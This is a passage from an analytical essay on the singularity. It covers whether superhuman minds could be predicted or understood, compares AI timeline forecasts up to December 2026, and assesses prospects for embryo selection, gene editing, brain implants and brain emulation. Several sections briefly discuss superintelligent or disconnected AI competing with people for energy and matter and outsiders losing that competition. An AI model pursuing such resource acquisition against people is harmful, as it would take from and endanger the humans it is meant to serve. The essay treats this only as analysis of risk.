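People could fail to predict superhuman minds but still come to understand them later. However, Vinge compares the likely gap to the one between a human and a chimpanzee or even a goldfish, which suggests that people would never understand them.

The computer scientist Hal Finney took up a similar comparison in the 1998 debate and found it less discouraging than it sounds. Insects can't understand human society, but their instincts work as a rough model of the world that predicts some human behaviour. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people trying to catch them, and cockroaches thrive in people's houses. People might similarly learn a few useful facts about superhuman minds while missing most of what those minds were thinking. The comparison is still not very comforting, because insects' instincts didn't prepare them for insecticide,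 and the species that do well around people adapted through many generations of trial and error.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects comparisons with animals. He thinks that people differ from other animals in kind because they can create explanations, and that any mind with this ability can in principle understand anything that can be explained. In his view, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with time, notes and computers.

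Even if Deutsch is right in principle, the practical gap could be very large. If a superintelligence thought a million times as fast as a person, a line of reasoning that took it one minute would take a person almost two years. Damien Sullivan remarked in the 1998 debate that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, even though people design and build them. Large teams manage by dividing up the work, but that may be too slow if what they are studying keeps changing.

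Deutsch's view also offers less foresight than it seems to. He thinks people can't predict the content of future discoveries, because anyone who could state a discovery in full would already have made it. Physicists in 1890 couldn't have predicted nuclear power stations, although they could have understood an explanation of one. For Deutsch, a superintelligence's discoveries would be unpredictable in the same way human discoveries always have been.

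The philosopher David Roden also separates understanding from prediction. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he defines the Wide Human as a network of people and everything that both depends on them and contributes to the network, including farm animals, phones and toothbrushes. Something becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to live and reproduce outside this network, or when it descends from something that did. Current AI isn't posthuman in this sense, because people have to build it, maintain it and supply its power.

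Roden argues that nobody can work out in advance what a disconnected being would be like. The technologies that might lead to one don't exist yet, and the only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build it. He thinks the result would probably be emergent, meaning that people could discover it only by letting the process run. In an earlier abstract (2011), he allows one exception, a simulation of the process, but suggests that a powerful enough simulation might itself start a singularity.

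After a disconnection, people could study the new beings like anything else. Roden sees no reason to assume they would be impossible to understand, because he doesn't believe in a fixed human essence that would permanently limit what people can grasp. The same technology might also produce go-betweens. For example, if posthumans gave up language for another format of thought, some beings might be able to use both.

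Roden concludes from this that people have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman, because they have a duty to judge what their technology might lead to and can judge posthuman life only once it exists. One objection is that some disconnections could be disastrous, which would make this a bad way to learn. Roden replies that a rule forbidding any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology.

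Roden's case for unpredictability is weaker than his case for eventual understanding. People can predict some things about the result of a disconnection without knowing which technology will cause it. By Roden's definition, a disconnected being would have to get energy and materials without human help, so it would be likely to compete with people for some of them. His definition also separates two events that Vinge treats as one. A superintelligent AI that still relied on human-run power stations would fall beyond Vinge's horizon without being posthuman, while a simple self-replicating machine could be posthuman without being very intelligent.

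### Different horizons for participants and observers

An event horizon also exists only relative to an observer. Hutter compares insiders, who are minds running on the accelerating computers, with outsiders, who are ordinary humans watching from the physical world.

If all the insiders and their simulated surroundings speed up together, nothing seems to change for them except that the outside world appears to slow down. In Solomonoff's series of ever faster doublings, outsiders see computer speed go to infinity at month 48, but the insiders experience each doubling as two more years of ordinary work. Because infinitely many doublings come before month 48, the insiders never reach it from their point of view.

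Outsiders, by contrast, would struggle to follow events inside. If the insiders ran a thousand times as fast as people, one day outside would be 2.7 years inside. Outsiders could record that day and replay it at a speed they could follow, but watching it would take 2.7 years, and they would fall further behind every day. Hutter expects their recording equipment to become inadequate eventually, so that they could measure only crude physical properties such as heat. He adds that an efficient society would compress its information, and because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, outsiders might see no sign of intelligence.

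How well outsiders fare depends on how computing grows. If a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers, outsiders can watch from a distance. If the computers spread and use up more and more matter, outsiders have to compete for it or flee, and Hutter expects them to lose.

Hutter's examples don't fully support his conclusion that perhaps nobody would witness an intelligence explosion. Insiders who became more intelligent as well as faster could notice the change by comparing their new work with their old. Outsiders could notice a sudden run of new medicines or spacecraft even if they couldn't read the messages that led to them. But Hutter is right that one process can look like a sudden break to one group and ordinary progress to another, so there is no single horizon that everyone reaches on the same date.

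### Does the horizon recede?

Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 debate that the singularity is like a horizon, which nobody ever reaches. As people become more intelligent, he said, they can see further ahead, but they always regard themselves as ordinary humans and still find something ahead incomprehensible. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might reasonably call it a horizon. He preferred "singularity" because he expected the change to be too large for people to adapt to as they had to earlier technologies, and because he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person.

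The horizon recedes only if the observer keeps up with AI. Suppose intelligence has a single scale, people score 100, and the best AI also scores 100 today but its score keeps doubling. The table shows when the AI would overtake observers with different scores.

| Observer's score | AI doubles every year | AI doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (unenhanced) | Today | Today |
| 200 | 1 year | 3 months |
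| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 6.6 years | 20 months |
| 200 now, doubling as fast as the AI | Never | Never |

A single enhancement, however large, only delays the date at which an observer reaches the horizon. An observer a hundred times as intelligent as an ordinary person gains less than seven years in the slower case and less than two in the faster one. Enhancement keeps the horizon away only if it continues and keeps pace with AI. Vinge said in his 2010 talk that many enthusiasts hope people who gradually become more intelligent will find the singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions. He thought gradual enhancement was possible, but that sudden, extreme enhancement wouldn't be especially safe.

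Keeping up would help people understand events as they happened, but it wouldn't let them see far ahead. If predicting a mind's choices in detail takes equal intelligence, an enhanced person can't predict in detail what their more intelligent future self will choose. A superintelligence that designs a successor has the same problem. According to Arbital, it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, so it has to rely on general reasoning about the successor's goals and methods. Deep Blue's programmers were in this position when they built a machine that could beat them at chess.

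### What people can predict

Some predictions about a world with superintelligence assume much more than others. The confidence levels below are rough judgements, and each applies only if the assumptions beside it hold.

| Prediction | Confidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No mind will send signals faster than light | Very high | Present physics is right about this |
| A superintelligence will usually achieve a goal that people know it has | High | The goal is physically possible, and no equally capable mind opposes it |
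| A superintelligence will try to get more energy and computing power | Moderate to high | It has ambitious, long-term goals and few restrictions |
| Minds that seek resources will become common | Moderate | Many separate minds compete and can copy themselves, and nobody enforces limits |
| The economy will double within months or weeks | Low to moderate | The next transition resembles the last two, and machines can do nearly all work, including building more machines |
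| Particular inventions, institutions or plans will appear | Very low | People can guess the details of choices made by more intelligent minds |

Confidence in a prediction also depends on confidence in its assumptions. Someone could be 90% sure that a superintelligence with a known goal would achieve it but only 20% sure of knowing the goal. They should then put the chance of being right about both at 18%.

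The table leaves out the question most people care about, which is how superintelligent minds would treat them, because the answer depends so heavily on what those minds want. If developers could choose an AI's goals and reliably check that it had them, people could predict how it would treat them in roughly the way an amateur predicts that Deep Blue will win. If developers can't do this, the safest prediction is that a superintelligence would have uses for many of the resources people need.

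## How well can the date be predicted?

Nobody has yet predicted the date of the singularity, or of human-level AI, reliably enough to deserve much trust. The best-known early predictions whose dates have passed were too soon, sometimes by decades. Since 2025 most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

In November 2026 several well-informed forecasters thought AI would probably replace human AI researchers, or match people at most mental work, by about 2028. That spring, the median expert on a large panel had predicted 2050 for a similar-sounding milestone. The two groups were asked at different times about different milestones, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

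### Dates that have failed and dates still open

The table combines the best-known singularity forecasts with three from the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). Those three are by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky and by Hans Moravec.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Main basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Early AI programs | Failed |
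| Good | 1965 or 1966 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Judgement about how soon engineers could build brain-like machines | Failed |
| Minsky | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence by 1978 | Early AI programs | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010 | Growth of computing power | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Growth of computing power | Open |
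| Yudkowsky | 1996 | The singularity in 2021 | Growth of computing speed | Failed, and he had withdrawn it |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by about 2029, the singularity in 2045 | Computing power per dollar | Both open |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI would be a surprise before 2040 | Judgement that software would be hard | Open |

Vinge's range has four years left. Someone who counts superhuman mathematics as superhuman intelligence could say that it has already come true.

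The hardware trend behind Moravec's date held up much better than the population growth behind von Foerster's, since computers did become enormously faster. But nobody in 2010 knew how to turn that speed into general ability. Chalmers thought software was the main bottleneck, so he gave a later date than Kurzweil.

A list of famous failures can't show how often AI forecasts fail, because people remember the embarrassing ones. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a broader sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions disagreed considerably, and the most common kind put AI 15 to 25 years away. If people keep giving that answer whatever year it is, they are probably not learning much from the evidence.

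Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So their study doesn't show that expertise is useless here, though the disagreement among experts is still a reason to doubt their predictions.

### The recent record

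Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

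The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. But in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

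AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September, only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest public predictions, so its sample is biased towards bold claims, whereas Todd looked mainly at surveys and at forecasts of specific numbers.

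Neither record directly tests forecasts of human-level AI. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon implied. So people who underestimated benchmark scores may still have been right about how far off human-level AI is.

### What forecasters expect now

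The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published one of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. All the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

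These are the group's own judgements, based on several models. The simple ones extrapolate measures such as AI's skill at choosing experiments, or how much faster staff say AI makes them work, and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A fuller model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher when fitted only to METR's latest estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. The date is later if the model is also fitted to the small speed-up from AI in May.

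Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports on other forecasters who now expect superhuman AI soon, including the group Sentinel, which moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do, a much lower standard than beating top experts.

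HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third if development continues at its present pace.

The latest of these dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to use as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

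The published median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Multiplying the panel's figures together gives a rough estimate of the overall chances, rough because the figures are medians.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the experts' answers imply that the overall chance of AGI is below 50% in 2050 and reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

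Experts in the same survey estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a scale that Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. On average, they gave an 11% chance to the highest level, which is comparable to the rise of humans, and a 35% chance to a level comparable to electricity.

### How much depends on the definition

The choice of definition alone can move one person's forecast by more than three years. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* gives one forecaster's median dates, from earlier in 2026, for three milestones: early 2031 for AI that contributes more to AI research than human staff do, mid-2032 for TED-AI, and late 2034 for AI that can match people in conflict and across the whole chain of technology AI depends on.

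Wording can matter far more than that. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. As a group, respondents gave an even chance by 2047 when asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but only by 2116 when asked about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. The 69-year gap between these answers shows how unstable such forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's question mentioned every non-physical occupation, which may have pushed its dates later.

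### Comparing two forecasts in detail

The AI Futures Project's forecast of TED-AI and the panel's forecast of AGI are close enough to compare, since both concern AI that can do nearly all mental work. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat 90th-percentile professionals. But the panel's AGI also has to be for sale and reasonably cheap, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. A company could have TED-AI for years before those conditions were met.

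The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would prevent TED-AI from arriving before 2028, the forecast falls to about 25–46%. If the developer also needs five years to release the system, cut its cost and convince the panel, the forecast implies at least a 25–46% chance of the panel's AGI by the end of 2032. The panel's answers imply only a 20% chance by 2039, so the two forecasts still differ after these allowances.

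The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and before METR's report on Anthropic. The forecaster whose median for TED-AI was mid-2032 also wrote before METR's report, and gave TED-AI only a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the AI Futures Project's median is now about the start of 2028, later news might explain four or five of the 22 years between its date and the panel's. Different definitions might explain another five. These rough figures leave about 12 years, slightly more than half the gap, as real disagreement, though some of that could come from wording.

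Most of the real disagreement seems to be about how fast AI will improve. When the survey began, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies doubling about every seven months, but gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Together, these answers imply that the doubling time would lengthen to at least two years after 2026. People answer such questions separately and may not check that their answers are consistent, but the implied slowdown is very different from a forecast that AI will speed up its own development.

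AI reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd notes that the panel's forecasts on other benchmarks were also too low. These low forecasts are a good reason to expect the panel to give an earlier date if the institute asks again, but not to expect 2028. A panel can be wrong about the next year's software tests and still be right that AI will take decades to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation.

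### Are the forecasts converging?

The forecasts are not converging on one date. Several of the November forecasts cluster around 2027 and 2028, but they are for different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. The panel's medians are 21 and 24 years away, within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found most popular in 2012.

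Nor have the AI Futures Project's own dates moved steadily in one direction:

- In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027.
- At the end of that year it moved its dates later. As The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's own forecast was now "around 2030", and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group complained that the press had misreported the change, and said it had never been confident in 2027.
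- In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August the dates barely changed, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain.
- In November Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

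Forecasters who use evidence well should change their forecasts when they learn something surprising, and they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. But the size of the November change shows how little the earlier models had established. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's extra speed to AI, which implies about a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group.

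The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, has been more accurate than its models. Todd reports that AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of its period. This shows some skill at predicting the direction and rough speed of progress, but not yet at predicting the date of an intelligence explosion, because none has happened.

Shared evidence explains much of the move towards earlier years. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest reason, and Christiano relies on that report and the recent mathematics. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He cites the mathematics and a test in which AI got better at designing experiments and interpreting their results. That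 test didn't measure how well AI chooses which problems to work on.

Several forecasts based on the same report are worth little more than one. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, or if the speed-up fades, many of these dates will be wrong for the same reason. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

The people who give these warnings may also be copying one another to some extent. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, and they read one another's drafts. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland both commented on Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gave Anthropic's forecast only about a 6% chance of coming true. Their willingness to disagree counts against simple copying. So does Legg's record, because in 2011 he was already giving dates around 2028, long before the others adopted similar dates.

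Earlier forecasters had to guess how much computing power would amount to human intelligence, and today's face a similar problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, but that also requires guessing what speed-up would be enough. An error in that guess could move the forecast date by years, even if every trend continued as they expect.

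## How far and how fast can human minds be enhanced?

People can already raise human intelligence slightly, but no method available in late 2026 would produce a person more intelligent than anyone alive today. The methods that might in theory do so depend on techniques that don't exist yet. People who work with AI tools are becoming more capable much faster, mainly because the tools are improving.

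The speed of any route depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes. For the genetic routes, researchers usually give the gain in IQ points. IQ scores have a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If scores followed the same bell curve all the way up, the most intelligent of eight billion people would score about 195. A child of average parents would therefore need to gain more than 95 points to reach the level Chalmers calls AI+.

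### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. To compare embryos for intelligence, a company gives each one a polygenic score, which adds up the embryo's DNA variants, weighting each by how strongly it was associated with intelligence in a large study. The procedure doesn't change the DNA, so the parents can choose only among the combinations their own genes produced.

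American parents can already buy embryo screening that predicts intelligence. A patient in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* paid about $10,000, while NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) gives prices of up to $50,000, with IVF costing thousands more. NPR reports that the companies have scored thousands of embryos and helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies. The children are too young for anyone to check predictions about their adult intelligence.

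The expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos, compared with choosing one at random, is roughly

gain = 15 × r × 0.71 × 1.54 ≈ 16.3 × r

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and r is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ. The factor 0.71, or 1/√2, appears because embryos from the same parents vary less than unrelated people do. The factor 1.54 is how far, in standard deviations, the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies above the average.

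The gain then depends on r, whose square is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3%. They combined the DNA of real people at random to simulate ten embryos for each of 500 couples, and found an average gain of about 3 IQ points, close to the 3.4 that the formula gives. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points.

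Five years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, had estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This requires a genetic score that explains about half of all variation in IQ, and no such score existed at the time.

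Company claims now fall between these two estimates. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics advertised a 14-point difference for ten embryos. This is the expected gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Parents who chose at random would get an average embryo, and Nucleus's whitepaper gives the gain over an average embryo as about 7 points. In 2025 a rival, Herasight, reported a score of almost the same accuracy.

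| Estimate | Share of IQ variation the score explains | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues (2019) | 4.3%, measured | About 3 points |
| Nucleus (2026) | 19%, company's figure | About 7 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom (2014) | About 50%, assumed | 11.5 points |

Nucleus tested its score on siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using a reasoning test that takes only a few minutes. Results on such a short test vary a good deal between sittings, and the 19% includes an upward adjustment for this. Without the adjustment, the score would explain about 12% of the variation and the formula would give 5.5 points. The adjustment is reasonable if the test's errors are random, because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one short test. But it can't show that the score predicts general intelligence rather than skill at this type of question.

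The adjustment also explains part of a dispute about how large the gain can be. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos with even the best possible score of this type would gain only about 6 points. Nucleus's claimed gain exceeds that limit only with the adjustment.

Other bodies are more sceptical. Freedom Bunker reports that the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify a couple's most intelligent embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Even if the average gain were 7 points, the watchdog's objection would stand, because parents could still often choose the wrong embryo. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families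 with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest. They also calculated that a child chosen from ten embryos, using a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125. The child would therefore still have about a one in four chance of a below-average IQ.

A gain of 7 IQ points is worth having because it would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. For comparison, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points.

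Choosing from more embryos would help little. Karavani and colleagues estimate that choosing from 1,000 embryos would bring about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten, and an exact calculation that assumes a bell curve gives 2.1 times. However, SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* describes the small number of embryos per IVF cycle as a main limit on what selection can achieve. Improving the score helps more, but a score that explains four times as much of the variation only doubles the gain.

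Waiting for children to grow up is the slowest part of embryo selection. A child whose parents choose an embryo in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. If each generation gained 7 IQ points and had children at 30, average families would need 14 generations, or about four centuries, to gain more than 95 points. This estimate is optimistic because selection gradually reduces the differences among embryos that it depends on.

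### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom describe iterated embryo selection, which avoids waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would select the highest-scoring embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. A round might take six months or less, so ten rounds could fit into five years.

They estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten could add up to 65 points and ten rounds up to 130, enough to take a child of average parents past the 195 mark. Both figures are upper limits and again assume the score that explains half of all variation. The score would also become less reliable with each round, because many of the variants it counts don't affect intelligence themselves but tend to be inherited along with variants that do, and repeated mixing of the DNA breaks up these combinations.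 Nobody has seen a person with so many favourable variants at once, so the assumption that their effects keep adding up is untested, and testing it would require bringing up the first such children.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice, and the mice had healthy young. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9% of the fertilised eggs survived to the stage at which clinics normally transfer embryos, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes.

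Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so parents would no longer be limited to the variants they carry. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in early human embryos. The group detected no chromosome damage, a serious problem with older methods, but still called clinical use premature.

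Raising intelligence through gene editing would be much harder than correcting one faulty gene, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each correct edit added 0.1 IQ points, matching a 7-point gain from selection would take 70 edits, each of which could go wrong. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, since editing the others would not raise it. A polygenic score can predict well without this knowledge, as long as the variants it counts are usually inherited with the causal ones.

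Companies working on embryo editing are mostly targeting inherited disease. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics is testing its editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. It also notes that using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that two American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, closed within about a year without announcing a scientific breakthrough. Another start-up, Preventive, has raised nearly $30 million. Even if a company learned to edit embryos for intelligence next year, the first researchers born from those embryos would start work around the middle of the century.

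### Brain implants

An implant could in principle enhance an adult, so there would be no need to wait for a child to grow up. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record the activity of neurons, and software translates it into commands, such as one to move a cursor. Some implants also stimulate neurons to send information into the brain.

So far these devices have been for patients, most of them paralysed or unable to speak clearly, and the aim has been to restore abilities they have lost. A 2024 review by Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted only 67 people who had received them in trials by the end of 2023. Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024 and had 21 people in its trials two years later. No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent.

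The best data rates from brain implants are approaching those of ordinary hands and voices. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could select targets on a screen at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. At Stanford in 2023, a woman with motor neurone disease produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak, although the software got about one word in four wrong. At the University of California, Davis, a man with the same disease reached 97.5% accuracy at about 32 words a minute.

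Healthy people may not be able to get much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second across very different tasks. An expert typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English text is so predictable. Speech comes to about 13 bits per second, and people who memorise a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold take in about 12. The eyes, by contrast, gather over a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's implant would let a healthy person communicate no faster than they already can by telephone.

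This estimate counts only differences that matter for the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. More electrodes would capture more of that extra activity, but a person may not make more useful choices each second, because they still have to work out what to do next.

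Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second. They are right that the estimate leaves out most of the brain's fast, unconscious control, such as keeping a runner upright on rough ground. An implant might use some of this capacity to control an extra robotic arm, but it is less clear how the capacity would help someone prove a theorem.

A stronger objection is that a low data rate doesn't imply low intelligence. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most 5 bits, however brilliant the move. Deep Blue beat Kasparov while sending out very little information. Zheng and Meister's finding therefore doesn't rule out an implant that makes people more intelligent, but it does show that a faster connection probably wouldn't be enough and that the implant would have to improve the thinking itself.

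Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the working day typing and the rest reading and thinking. An implant that tripled typing speed would save less than 7% of the day. Doubling thinking speed would save far more, but nobody knows how an implant could do that.

Vinge saw much of this difficulty in 1993. He thought that an implant carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. But he expected that just putting a grid of electrodes into an adult brain wouldn't add anything to its existing pathways. He suggested placing the electrodes in an animal embryo while its brain was still developing, so that the brain could grow around them. If enhancement requires this, implants have the same problem as embryo selection, because the person has to grow up first.

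Companies can update an implant's decoding software within weeks, but a new type of implant needs animal tests, surgery and clinical trials, which usually take years. Replacing an implant also requires another operation, so someone who received the best device of 2026 might still be using it when much better ones were available.

### Brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers have to scan it in enough detail, turn the scan into a model of how its neurons work together, and run the model on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body.

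Scanning has advanced the most. To map a brain, researchers usually preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use AI to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The first complete map of a nervous system, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a tiny worm. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A 2025 map of a male fly's whole central nervous system covered about 166,000 neurons.

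Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains at this level of detail. The largest well-known example, from the MICrONS project in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. Images of a similar piece of human brain took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

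A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly, or about 19 doublings. Between 1986 and 2025, the largest complete map doubled in size about every 4.3 years. At that average pace, a human map would take about 80 more years. If AI and better microscopes reduced the doubling time to one year, it would take about 20.

A brain map shows which neurons connect to which, but it gives much less information about how strong each connection is, how chemical signals change a neuron's behaviour or how the connections change as the animal learns. Nearly forty years after the worm's brain was mapped, nobody has emulated everything the worm does. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's map to build a simple model of its brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But the model doesn't learn, and it isn't a copy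 of any individual fly's mind.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides what is needed to emulate a brain into recordings of its activity, maps of its structure, and models that combine the two. There is a serious gap in the recordings. Researchers can record most of the neurons in a worm or a young fish, because these animals are tiny and transparent, but only a small fraction of those in a mouse or a person. Without fuller recordings, it is hard to fill in what the map leaves out or to check whether the model behaves like the original brain.

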